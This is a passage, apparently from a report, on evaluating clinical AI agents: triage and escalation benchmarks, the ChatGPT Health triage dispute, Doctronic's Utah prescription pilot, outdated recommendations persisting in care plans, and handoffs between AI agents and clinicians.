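Nine of the ten agents completed their tasks at similar rates, but stronger models were much better at triage. Even the best failed at triage in about one conversation in eight. Agents often acted on administrative requests without checking for a medical problem. In mental health emergencies, some recognised suicidal thoughts but did not give the patient a crisis line number. This was the most common safety failure, and it accounted for nearly all of the strongest models' rare outright safety failures.

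The pass rates probably overstate how well the agents handled the cases that mattered most, because the graders gave a passing score of 4 by default when a conversation gave the agent little to triage. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were also among both the models tested and the graders, although the graders did not know which model they were grading. Licensed clinicians checked a sample of 75 conversations, and the automated scores came within one point of theirs in 79–93% of cases, depending on the dimension, but one point on the five-point scale can be the difference between passing and failing.

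A triage grade also does not measure the escalation rate. An agent could pass by sending an urgent message to the patient's doctor, but no real doctor was there to open it, so the benchmark could not test the deadline or the proof of delivery.

Goodman and Morgan (2026) point out in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that human oversight of autonomous agents depends on the AI recognising its own limits. They compare the supervising clinician to a school principal, who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. They think AI is much worse at identifying when to escalate than at solving difficult medical problems. If they are right, hospitals that rely on an agent to escalate whenever it is unsure may miss problems.

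*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence in its triage decision. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times and reported high confidence every time, so a rule that sent only low-confidence cases to a clinician would have caught none of these errors. A rule based on the patient's words or test results could still work, because it does not depend on the chatbot's stated confidence.

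### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, tested it within days. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. The 16 variants of each version produced 960 responses in total.

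ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians had set the correct level for each case, or two acceptable levels if the case was borderline. In the cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health did worst on the most and least urgent ones. For emergencies, it under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses (52%), recommending a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours. For patients who could have stayed at home, it over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses (65%), mostly by one level, and never recommended going to an emergency department.

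The 64 emergency responses covered only two illnesses, diabetic ketoacidosis and a severe asthma attack, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma reply, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, then played it down. In a separate test on stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta, none of its 128 responses under-triaged the patient. The 52% error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general, because it comes from two conditions in which the urgency depends on how the illness is developing.

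The main criticism of the test is that ChatGPT Health had to answer by choosing a letter and could not ask the patient questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same descriptions, varying the wording and the answer format. The under-triage rate on the four emergency descriptions changed considerably.

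| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters only | 21% |

The models looked worse when they answered in free text. They typically told the patient to seek care that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for instance, a blood sugar reading was high. The graders scored only the main recommendation, so they recorded such replies as under-triage. A physician who reviewed two of these replies considered both safe, and also disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma case was an emergency.

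Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health. They also acknowledge that the models wrote a new reply for each format, so the change in the figures could partly reflect different advice. OpenAI made a related objection, telling the British medical magazine Pulse that the study did not reflect typical use of the product and that the model is continuously updated. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real use to be harder, because people leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice.

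A chatbot that can ask for a blood sugar reading may reach a better decision than one that has to guess, but the patient may never reply. Under the four-part definition, telling a patient to "go to hospital if your reading is high" does not complete an escalation until somebody knows the reading. A hospital's agent could set a deadline for the answer and alert a nurse if none came. A consumer chatbot usually has no nurse to alert, so it matters more that its first answer is cautious.

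ChatGPT Health can display a banner with details of a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only his symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal blood test results. This difference is harder to attribute to the required answer format, which was essentially the same in both versions, and normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. Across seven suicide scenarios, each in two versions, the banner appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions.

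Comments from friends or relatives had a smaller effect. In borderline cases, they raised the share of altered recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, but nearly all the altered ones stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

### Results from live services

Hippocratic AI, whose agents telephone patients, is one of the few companies that have published escalation figures from real patients. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the company's audits of live calls, the error rate for human escalation was 7.4% for the main model alone and 0.07% for the full system, in which more than 30 other models supervise the main one. The comparison suggests that separate checks can catch many mistakes, although the company audited its own product. A single error rate also does not show how many urgent patients the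 system missed. If one call in 1,000 needed a human, an agent that never escalated would have an error rate of 0.1%.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the chatbot in Utah's pilot with Doctronic confirms the user's identity, asks about medical history and checks the prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor at Doctronic's own telehealth service. The need for new laboratory tests is one reason for a transfer, according to TechTarget.

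Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results from the first five months, when doctors were still reviewing every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and doctors considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Per 100 requests, the results were roughly as follows.

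| | Doctor thought a renewal was fine | Doctor wanted more information or agreed with the escalation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| AI escalated | 9 | 19 |

If the first doctor's opinion is the standard, about 26 requests in 100 needed human attention before any renewal, and the AI escalated about 75% of them. But a second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals and usually agreed with the AI. Only 3% of the renewals the AI recommended, or about two requests in 100, were approved by neither doctor. If only those count as missed escalations, the AI escalated about 90% of the cases that needed it. Its under-escalation rate could therefore be about 10% or 25%, depending on whose judgment is the standard, which is a good reason to define in advance when the AI should escalate.

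Doctronic's system had a higher share of warranted escalations than the invented example, 69% compared with 15%, but this doesn't mean it is better at deciding when to escalate. About a quarter of its requests needed a human, while only 1% of contacts in the example did, and escalations are more likely to be warranted when urgent or complicated cases are common.

These figures have other weaknesses. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although Utah has started an independent review. The doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might approve the renewal too, and the case would count as a success in the table.

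The state's own update is reassuring but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing no, minor or minor-to-moderate risk. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report harm from a renewal only if the company becomes aware of the harm. A patient who suffers a side effect weeks later may see another doctor, who has no reason to contact Doctronic.

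The patient's regular doctor may not know about the prescription renewal. Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although it sends renewal data to a network that electronic medical record systems can access. When the system escalates a case, it goes to a doctor licensed in Utah who may never have met the patient. A rule that only requires escalation to a qualified person would therefore allow a doctor who doesn't know why the patient takes the drug.

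The draft agreement requires monthly reports that are better than a simple incident count. They must include how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. The state can therefore estimate both missed and needless escalations, as long as doctors keep reviewing enough of the renewals the AI approves.

That review is due to shrink. Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. Healthesystems described a second phase in which doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made. The difference matters because dangerous approvals are rare. If 3% of 1,000 AI-approved renewals were inappropriate, a full review could find all 30, but a 10% sample would include only about three, too few to show whether the system is getting worse.

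Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more prescriptions when doctors consider its escalations overly cautious. This could save patients time, but it could also cause the system to miss more cases that need a doctor. The company should check the renewals the system approves after each change. Pharmacists could provide another check, since they can send any AI renewal to a Doctronic doctor. Each time they do, the state could investigate whether the AI should have escalated the request itself.

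*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. An agent that manages a care plan has more chances to miss a reason to escalate than one that renews a prescription, because the patient's condition can change after the agent's first decision.

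## Recommendations that outlive their reasons

Unsafe persistence occurs when an AI agent managing a care plan continues or repeats a recommendation that it should have revised in light of new information. Advice that was wrong from the start is an ordinary error, which a reviewer could have found on the first day.

### Three ways for advice to become outdated

The new information may concern the patient, medical knowledge or the software itself.

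| What changed | Why the old advice continues | Who could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient | The agent does not retrieve a new result, drug or symptom, or does not connect it with its earlier advice. | A clinician or pharmacist who reads the latest results, and sometimes the patient |
| Medical knowledge | A new guideline replaces an old one, but the model or the clinic's protocol still reflects the old one. | A specialist or committee that follows the guidelines |
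| The software | Someone changes a drug code or a database, but not the rules or stored memories that depend on it. | Someone who compares the system's output across many patients |

An outdated guideline or a faulty rule can affect every patient with the same condition, whereas an overlooked blood test endangers one. A clinician who learned the old guideline may also see nothing wrong with advice based on it.

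The causes can overlap. If a laboratory renames a test and the agent stops receiving the results, the agent will miss changes in patients because of a software fault. The hospital should record the software fault as the cause, since retraining the model would not restore the results.

### Twelve days of metformin advice

Metformin lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The kidneys remove it from the body, so it can build up when the kidneys fail and, in rare cases, contribute to a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. Doctors measure kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which falls as the kidneys get worse. In this invented example, a clinic's protocol is to stop metformin if the eGFR falls below 30.

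| Day | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The latest eGFR is 41, and the agent advises the patient to continue metformin. |
| 3 | A new result of 27 enters the record. |
| 5 | The agent repeats its advice. |
| 9 | The agent repeats its advice again. |
| 12 | The agent corrects the advice and tells the patient to stop. |

The clinic can calculate three measures from cases like this. The duration of persistence is the time from the new result to the correction, which is nine days here. The number of repeated outputs is two, excluding the advice on day 1, which was still correct. The timely revision rate is the share of such cases in which the agent revises its advice before a deadline. Suppose the deadline is two days, and over a year the eGFR of 50 patients falls below 30 while the agent is advising them to take metformin. If the agent revises its advice in time for 42 of them, the rate is 84%,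 and this patient is one of the eight failures.

The number of repeated outputs is misleading by itself because it depends on how often the agent sends messages. An agent that sent a message every day would have repeated the advice eight times between the result and the correction. An agent that sent one only on day 1 would not have repeated it at all, but the patient would have taken metformin for just as long.

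The average duration can also mislead if it includes only corrected cases. If the agent corrects nine cases after two days each and leaves a tenth uncorrected for three months, the average is still two days. The clinic should list uncorrected cases separately and state how long each has gone uncorrected.

As with escalation, the clock should start when the result becomes available to the agent and stop when the correction reaches the patient. If the result is available on day 3 and the patient reads the correction on day 14, the outdated recommendation persisted for 11 days.

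If a doctor sees the result on day 4 and decides to continue metformin for a stated reason, the persistence ends there even though the advice has not changed, because someone has reconsidered it in light of the result. If the agent advises stopping metformin and the doctor disagrees, continuing the drug does not count as persistence by the agent.

Current models sometimes make this kind of mistake. *RxEval* (2026), a test of medication recommendations, describes recurring errors by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one type, the model doesn't infer from laboratory values that a patient's kidneys are impaired and doesn't adjust the prescription. The paper's examples are illustrative, so they don't show how often the models make the mistake.

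### Hospital alerts that nobody missed

The best evidence from working hospitals comes from older software that uses fixed rules to remind doctors about tests and drugs. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. It estimates how many alerts were missing or extra by comparing the actual number with the number expected from other periods.

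| Alert | What went wrong | Duration | Estimated effect | How people found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule still used the old one. | More than three years | 9,774 missing alerts | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident. | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts | Researchers graphed all 201 active alerts |
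| Many different reminders | A software upgrade made them appear for the wrong patients. | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users reported it immediately |
| Drugs such as aspirin for heart disease | An outside service stopped recognising the drugs, so the alert appeared for patients already taking them. | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users reported it almost immediately |

Doctors quickly noticed the extra alerts, which included suggestions of mammograms and smear tests for a two-month-old boy, but they did not notice that other alerts were missing. The fault in the amiodarone alert was especially hard to spot because the alert kept working for patients whose records contained the old code. The alert was also meant to appear only after a year on the drug, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as new patients replaced those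 with the old code.

The lead alert was already working again when the researchers discovered the gap, because someone had removed the faulty conditions without documenting the change. The estimates are of alerts, and one child could have triggered several, so probably far fewer children were affected.

A doctor who relies on the reminders may take a missing alert to mean that no test is due, and that impression can last for years. The hospital could measure how long such a failure lasted, but a missing alert is not strictly a repeated recommendation, so it would have no repeated outputs to count.

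Similar failures happen elsewhere. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software, and 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. Users' reports helped uncover malfunctions at 24 of the sites, which suggests that many silent failures remained undiscovered. The respondents volunteered from a mailing list, so they may not represent hospitals in general. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of investigations by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, found that inactive radiology codes had prevented notifications and that a software upgrade had lost patients' recall appointments.

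*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined five years of data on 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon. It found 21 suspicious changes in how often alerts appeared. Four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and the researchers could not explain the other nine. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions. One alert, which reminded staff to give flu vaccinations before discharge, was off for two winters because the analyst who usually reactivated it was on leave both times.

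At that rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would have about one confirmed malfunction a year, and more if some of the unexplained changes were also faults. An agent that relies on the same codes and rules would have the same failures. It could also make them harder to notice, because a fluent summary of the patient's care would not show that one of the reminders it drew on had stopped working.

### Medical knowledge that has moved on

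Language models learn much of their medical knowledge from text written before their training. Older findings have had more time to spread through websites and later papers, so they may appear in that text more often than the research that replaced them.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested this with systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research and updates its conclusions. Of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, the answers to 512 had changed. In 2011, for example, a review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, the evidence suggested they may help a little.

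The researchers asked eight models whether the evidence supported a treatment, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated answer to 32–41% of the questions whose answers had changed. Random guessing would produce the outdated answer 33% of the time, so these figures are stronger evidence that the models did badly on these questions than that they preferred old knowledge. A manual check did find that models often cited old reviews. All eight models came out between August 2023 and January 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

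Stronger evidence comes from a newer test, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 questions about recommendations that had changed between editions of a guideline. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% and one of the other two wrong answers 3%. If it had been guessing at random when it didn't know, it would have chosen those two answers more often than the outdated one.

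GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better. Language models also wrote and checked the questions, so some of the supposedly correct answers may be wrong. But accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines, including some published before a model's training data ended.

Letting models search for the latest guideline had mixed results in this test. One set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but also retrieved web pages that contradicted it. A clinic could avoid some of these conflicts by limiting the agent to guidelines the clinic has approved, as long as someone keeps that collection up to date.

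To find out why an agent gives outdated advice, a clinic could borrow the design of *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026). It asks models for a recommendation under three conditions: with no guideline, with only the old recommendation, and with both the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. A model that fails only without the new evidence needs better access to guidelines, but search won't fix the problem if the model fails even when given that evidence.

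Clinics would need to repeat such tests whenever guidelines change. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes a cancer care test that researchers can regenerate automatically from each new edition of a major American guideline. The paper also reports that on 3–9% of questions, models stated the correct next step in their reasoning but did not choose it.

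### Revising a judgement

Even an agent with current medical knowledge may give too much weight to its own earlier opinion. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested this with the records of 2,000 intensive care patients. At up to four points during each patient's first day, a model estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, once from the patient's current data alone and once with its previous estimate added.

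The previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. In a further experiment, raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% while keeping the patient's data the same raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. An agent that reads its own old notes could therefore keep rating a patient as low-risk partly because it had done so before.

The model responded unevenly to new facts. Strong evidence that a patient's breathing was getting worse raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while equally strong evidence of improvement lowered it by 26. Part of the difference arose because low estimates have more room to rise than to fall, but adjusting for this did not remove the gap. An agent with the same bias might be slow to recommend reducing a treatment that a recovering patient no longer needs.

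Average error rose slightly when the model was told that its earlier estimate might be outdated. The next test used a fixed rule that kept the estimate influenced by the earlier one only if measurements such as oxygen levels had clearly moved in the same direction. Among the changes that affected accuracy, the share that reduced it fell from 60% to 47%, but the rule kept the influenced estimate in only 5.6% of cases. The results were still no more accurate on average than estimates made without the earlier one.

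The eight models in the study were small and freely available, and most of the detailed experiments used only Qwen3-8B, whose forecasts were barely better than chance to begin with (AUROC of about 0.54). Larger models may update more reliably, but two other tests give reason for caution. *CLIMB* (2026) presented GPT-5.6 with patients who had two equally serious illnesses, and the model identified the illness whose signs came first about twice as often as the other. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that kept to a diagnosis of infection through three rounds of a case and never identified the patient's relapsed bone marrow disease. That study gives only five examples of this kind of error, from three models.

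### Old facts in an agent's memory

An agent that follows a patient for years can't always reread the whole record, so developers give it a memory it can search. The search usually retrieves text that is similar in meaning to the question. An old insulin dose and a new one match a question about insulin equally well, so the agent may retrieve both or choose the wrong one.

*MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of handling patients' histories on the records of 91 hospital patients, which covered an average of 5.8 years. Outdated information was the largest category of error for seven of the eight. Asked for one patient's most recent result on a blood-clotting test, three systems answered 102.8 seconds, which was a result from earlier in the same hospital stay. The latest result was 38.6 seconds. A doctor who used the older result to adjust a blood thinner could give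 the patient a dangerous dose.

A new drug may supplement an old one, and a note entered today may describe last year, as *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi et al., 2026) points out. Replacing every old fact with the newest one would therefore not solve the problem. The paper's system keeps current facts in one store and moves replaced facts to another, with the reason for the change and a link to the newer fact. On one benchmark, it correctly identified 54% of the cases where one fact had replaced another, compared with 29% for simpler rules.

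A stronger model can partly make up for a weak memory, but GPT-5 still got about a third of the questions about changes in a patient's condition wrong. It scored 68% with this memory system and 66% when given as much of the original record as would fit.

*STALE* (2026), a test of general-purpose assistants, found that models could identify a memory as outdated and still not act on the newer information. They were especially likely to fail when a question assumed the old fact was still true. If a patient asks whether to take metformin before or after breakfast, an agent may therefore answer the question about timing without mentioning that the new kidney result in its memory may make the drug unsafe.

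*StaleBench* (2026) compared two memory arrangements that returned the same top search result for every question. When the model could not see the dates of the facts, its accuracy with the two arrangements still differed by 29.5 percentage points in one comparison and 65.6 in another. A hospital that checks only the first fact its agent retrieves could therefore miss much of the problem, so it has to check the agent's advice as well.

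### When the advice should stay the same

Frequent changes to recommendations can also harm patients. Someone who is dehydrated may have a low eGFR on Tuesday and a normal one on Friday. An agent that stopped metformin after the first result and restarted it after the second would confuse the patient and disrupt their blood sugar control. Lin, Jiang and colleagues argue in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (2026) that an agent should respond to meaningful changes without overreacting to temporary ones. *VeriDx* (2026) found that when information arrived in stages, leading models often added too many possible diagnoses and revised them erratically.

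If two medical societies recommend different treatments, an agent that follows one is not necessarily out of date, but a reviewer who prefers the other could wrongly count its advice as unsafe persistence with an outdated recommendation.

A clinic can deal with much of the problem of outdated recommendations by deciding in advance which new facts require a review. The review doesn't have to change the advice. These rules are invented examples.

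| New fact | What must happen | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An eGFR below 30 in a patient on metformin | The agent stops repeating its advice, and a clinician reviews the drug. | One day |
| An eGFR that has fallen by a quarter but is still above 30 | The patient has another test. | Two weeks |
| A new edition of the guideline that the clinic follows | A pharmacist checks every rule based on the old edition. | 30 days |
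| A change to a drug or laboratory code | An analyst tests every alert that uses the code. | Before the change takes effect |

With such rules, the timely revision rate should also count cases where a clinician reviewed the new fact and documented a decision to keep the plan. A doctor who suspects dehydration can then order another test without the clinic recording a failure. The rules also need to specify what the patient should do in the meantime, because a brief pause in metformin usually does little harm, but suddenly stopping a blood thinner or an epilepsy drug can be dangerous.

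Liu and Liu would also restrict the agent's permissions after such a change, as in the warfarin example. They would not let anyone use outdated evidence to close an entry in their ledger of obligations.

Fixed rules work less well for facts that nobody thought to list. A patient may mention three days of vomiting in a message about something else, or several small changes may together make a drug unsafe. One change can also affect other advice. If a doctor stops a drug, the blood tests that monitored it may no longer be necessary. *STALE* found that such knock-on effects were especially difficult for models. A clinic could limit the harm from outdated advice by giving every recommendation an expiry date, after which a clinician has to renew it. This would create more work, and busy clinicians might renew advice without much thought.

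A rule also cannot settle which of two conflicting guidelines is better. It can only ensure that the clinic chooses one and that reviewers judge the agent against that choice. Rules become outdated too, as the amiodarone alert did, so someone has to test them regularly. Statistical monitoring can help show when a rule has stopped working.

The clinic should also count unnecessary changes, because developers could otherwise raise the timely revision rate by making the agent revise its advice after every result. One simple measure is how often the agent changes a recommendation and then changes it back within two weeks.

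### Finding the patients who received the old advice

Advice the agent has already given can stay in use after the agent is corrected. Patients may still be taking a drug it recommended, and other doctors may have copied the recommendation into their letters. The hospital therefore has to find everyone who received the advice, much as a manufacturer traces the buyers of a faulty product.

A hospital can find outdated recommendations only if it has recorded who received each one and when, which facts the agent relied on, and which versions of the model, rule and guideline were in use. Liu and Liu propose similar records for their safety software, which would log what triggered each rule, the rule's version and the reason for any restriction. The links that Haghifam and colleagues keep between old and new facts could also help a hospital find advice based on a fact that has since changed.

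Hospitals have not always kept such records, even for simple alerts. To reconstruct what had happened to the lead test rule, Wright and colleagues had to restore old backup tapes, because the change log had no entries after 2006 and an automatic log did not work properly. In Oregon, each edit to an alert overwrote the previous version because the hospital did not use the software's option to keep old versions.

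A hospital should not ask the model to fill the gaps from memory. Guan and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly answered only 38% of questions about what an older edition of a guideline had recommended. An investigator needs the old edition itself to judge whether the advice was reasonable when the agent gave it.

Patients who should have received a recommendation but didn't are harder to trace because there is no message to search for. The hospital would have to run the corrected rule on its old records and list the patients who would have triggered an alert. For the lead test, that would mean finding children who were two years old during the 850-day gap and had no test result. Some would have moved away or been tested elsewhere, so the hospital should report both how many affected families it identified and how many it reached.

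## Handoffs between machine and clinician

Once a hospital has found the patients who received outdated advice, clinicians have to take over their cases from the agent. The task, its history or responsibility for it can get lost in the handoff. A nurse might receive a request to phone a patient without learning why the call matters, or know the whole history without realising that she is now responsible for the case.

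### Five steps from message to action

Splitting a handoff into steps lets a hospital see which step failed. In this invented example, an AI agent sends a clinic a request to take over the care of a patient on warfarin whose INR test is overdue.

| Step | Complete when | Example of a breakdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent | The message leaves the agent with the task, its history and a deadline. | The agent marks the case as transferred, but a software fault blocks the message. |
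| Received | The message reaches a named person who is on duty. | It goes to a nurse who is on leave. |
| Understood | That person can state the patient's condition, what the agent has done and what remains to be done. | The nurse sees that the last INR was normal but not that it is 12 weeks old. |
| Responsibility accepted | That person agrees to take the case. | The nurse assumes that the patient's family doctor will arrange the test. |
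| Action taken | That person does what the case requires, or records a reason not to. | The nurse accepts the case and forgets to call the patient. |

The hospital should record a failed handoff under the earliest step that went wrong, because a nurse who never received a message could not have understood or acted on it. If the agent was escalating an urgent case, a message that never reached anyone is also a failure to escalate.

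Liu and Liu consider a takeover complete only when the clinician has reconstructed the relevant history and accepted responsibility for the open obligations. If nobody accepts within a set time, the system contacts a backup while the agent's permissions stay restricted. A patient whose condition becomes critical goes to urgent care without waiting for anyone to accept the case.

### Alerts that doctors opened

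Software can easily record that someone opened a message, but this doesn't show that the handoff is complete. The best evidence comes from a Veterans Affairs (VA) medical centre in Houston. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about seriously abnormal scans. The researchers counted an alert as read if a clinician clicked on it within two weeks. They then searched the patients' records, and telephoned the clinicians where necessary, to find out whether anyone had followed up within four weeks.

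Clinicians left 18.1% of the alerts unopened, and 7.7% of all alerts received no timely follow-up. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Followed up in time, or no follow-up needed | Not followed up in time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened | 908 | 71 | 979 |
| Not opened | 196 | 21 | 217 |
| Total | 1,104 | 92 | 1,196 |

Clinicians had opened 71 of the 92 alerts that nobody followed up in time. Follow-up failed for 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A hospital that measured success by opened alerts would have counted those 71 alerts as successes. It would also have counted 196 unopened alerts as failures, although most of those patients got the care they needed. Some clinicians had acted on the scan report without opening the alert, and in other cases a colleague had dealt with it.

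The software may have contributed to the problem, because alerts disappeared from the clinician's list once opened. A doctor who read one between appointments and meant to deal with it later lost the reminder. Of the 92 delayed results, 26 led to a new diagnosis, including 11 cancers.

Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2010) had similar findings for laboratory results in *Notification of abnormal lab test results in an electronic medical record*. They tracked 1,163 alerts, and clinicians left 10.2% unopened. Of the opened alerts, 6.4% lacked timely follow-up, compared with 10.1% of the unopened ones. In both studies, opened alerts were slightly more likely to get timely follow-up, so reading them may have helped a little, but neither difference was statistically significant.

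In the imaging study, when an alert went to two clinicians, the odds that nobody would open it doubled, as did the odds that nobody would follow it up. Singh and colleagues suggest that each clinician may have assumed the other would act. Seven of the clinicians they telephoned volunteered that somebody else was responsible for the follow-up. An agent that copies its message to the whole team to be safe could cause the same confusion.

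When a radiologist also spoke to a clinician, the odds of a missed follow-up were 88% lower. This probably overstates how much a conversation helps, because radiologists tended to call about emergencies, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway. Still, a caller learns at once whether the other person has understood and will deal with the problem.

Breakdowns at the earlier steps can be easier to repair. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* investigated positive tests for hidden blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. A software configuration error kept more than a third of the positive results from reaching the patients' primary care clinicians. After staff corrected it, the share of results without timely follow-up fell from 29.9% to 5.4%. Training the clinicians to respond faster would have achieved little, because they never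 received many of the results.

### What counts as accepting a case

An "accept" button makes the fourth step easy to count, but clicks are an unreliable measure of whether a clinician has taken over. A doctor may phone the patient and change the dose without pressing the button, and the documented call is better evidence of responsibility than a click would be. A nurse may also press the button just to clear her screen, so the hospital records an acceptance even though no one has taken over.

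Refusing a case can be the right response. A clinician who has no authority to change a warfarin dose should decline, and the handoff still succeeds if the agent finds someone suitable before the deadline. A clinician may also accept the case and decide to wait, which counts as action if they record the reason and when to review the case.

Handoff breakdowns are harder to attribute around shift changes. Suppose a nurse accepts a case from the agent at 16:50 and goes home at 17:00. The agent's handoff to her was complete, so if the evening nurse never hears about the patient, the breakdown occurred between the two nurses. The hospital should still record it, because no one has done what the agent requested.

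Silence should never count as acceptance, as it did in the New Zealand warfarin case.

### Structured handoffs between clinicians

Hospitals have improved handoffs between clinicians by standardising what the outgoing one says and having the incoming one repeat it. The best-known method is I-PASS, an acronym for the five parts of the conversation. The table shows I-PASS applied to the warfarin case, with invented details.

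| Part of I-PASS | What the agent would convey |
| --- | --- |
| Illness severity | The patient was stable at the last test, but the current INR is unknown. |
| Patient summary | The patient takes warfarin after a clot in a vein. The last INR was 2.4, 84 days ago. |
| Action list | Arrange a test by tomorrow and review the result the same day. |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | A new antibiotic may have raised the INR. Any bleeding needs emergency care. |
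| Synthesis by receiver | The nurse restates the plan and says what she will do. |

In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues published a study of I-PASS among trainee doctors in nine children's hospitals, covering 10,740 admissions. After the hospitals introduced it, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Non-preventable adverse events hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from later patients being healthier. Handoffs took about as long as before.

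The study compared each hospital before and after the change instead of randomising hospitals, so other improvements could explain part of the result. The programme also included training, observation with feedback and a campaign to change habits, so a hospital that only formatted its agent's messages under the five headings would be copying the easiest part of the programme.

The last heading is the hardest to adapt. When one doctor restates a plan to another, the outgoing doctor can hear a misunderstanding and correct it. An agent could compare the nurse's restatement with its own list of open tasks, but it would miss anything absent from that list. Liu and Liu also propose that the handoff include what the agent has already done, what remains uncertain, which safeguards have weakened, and why the agent is handing off the case. A nurse who learned that the agent had closed the patient's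 only reminder would have a reason to set up another.

### Clinicians who review AI drafts

In many handoffs, the AI writes a draft that a clinician checks and signs. The signature shows that the clinician accepted responsibility for the text, but experiments suggest that signing is poor evidence that they understood it.

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and asked 20 primary care physicians to review them. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes two more studies. In a September 2026 study using simulated cases, junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and they did no better when the stakes were higher. In a randomised trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training, those who received faulty AI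 recommendations scored 76% for accuracy, compared with 90% in the control group.

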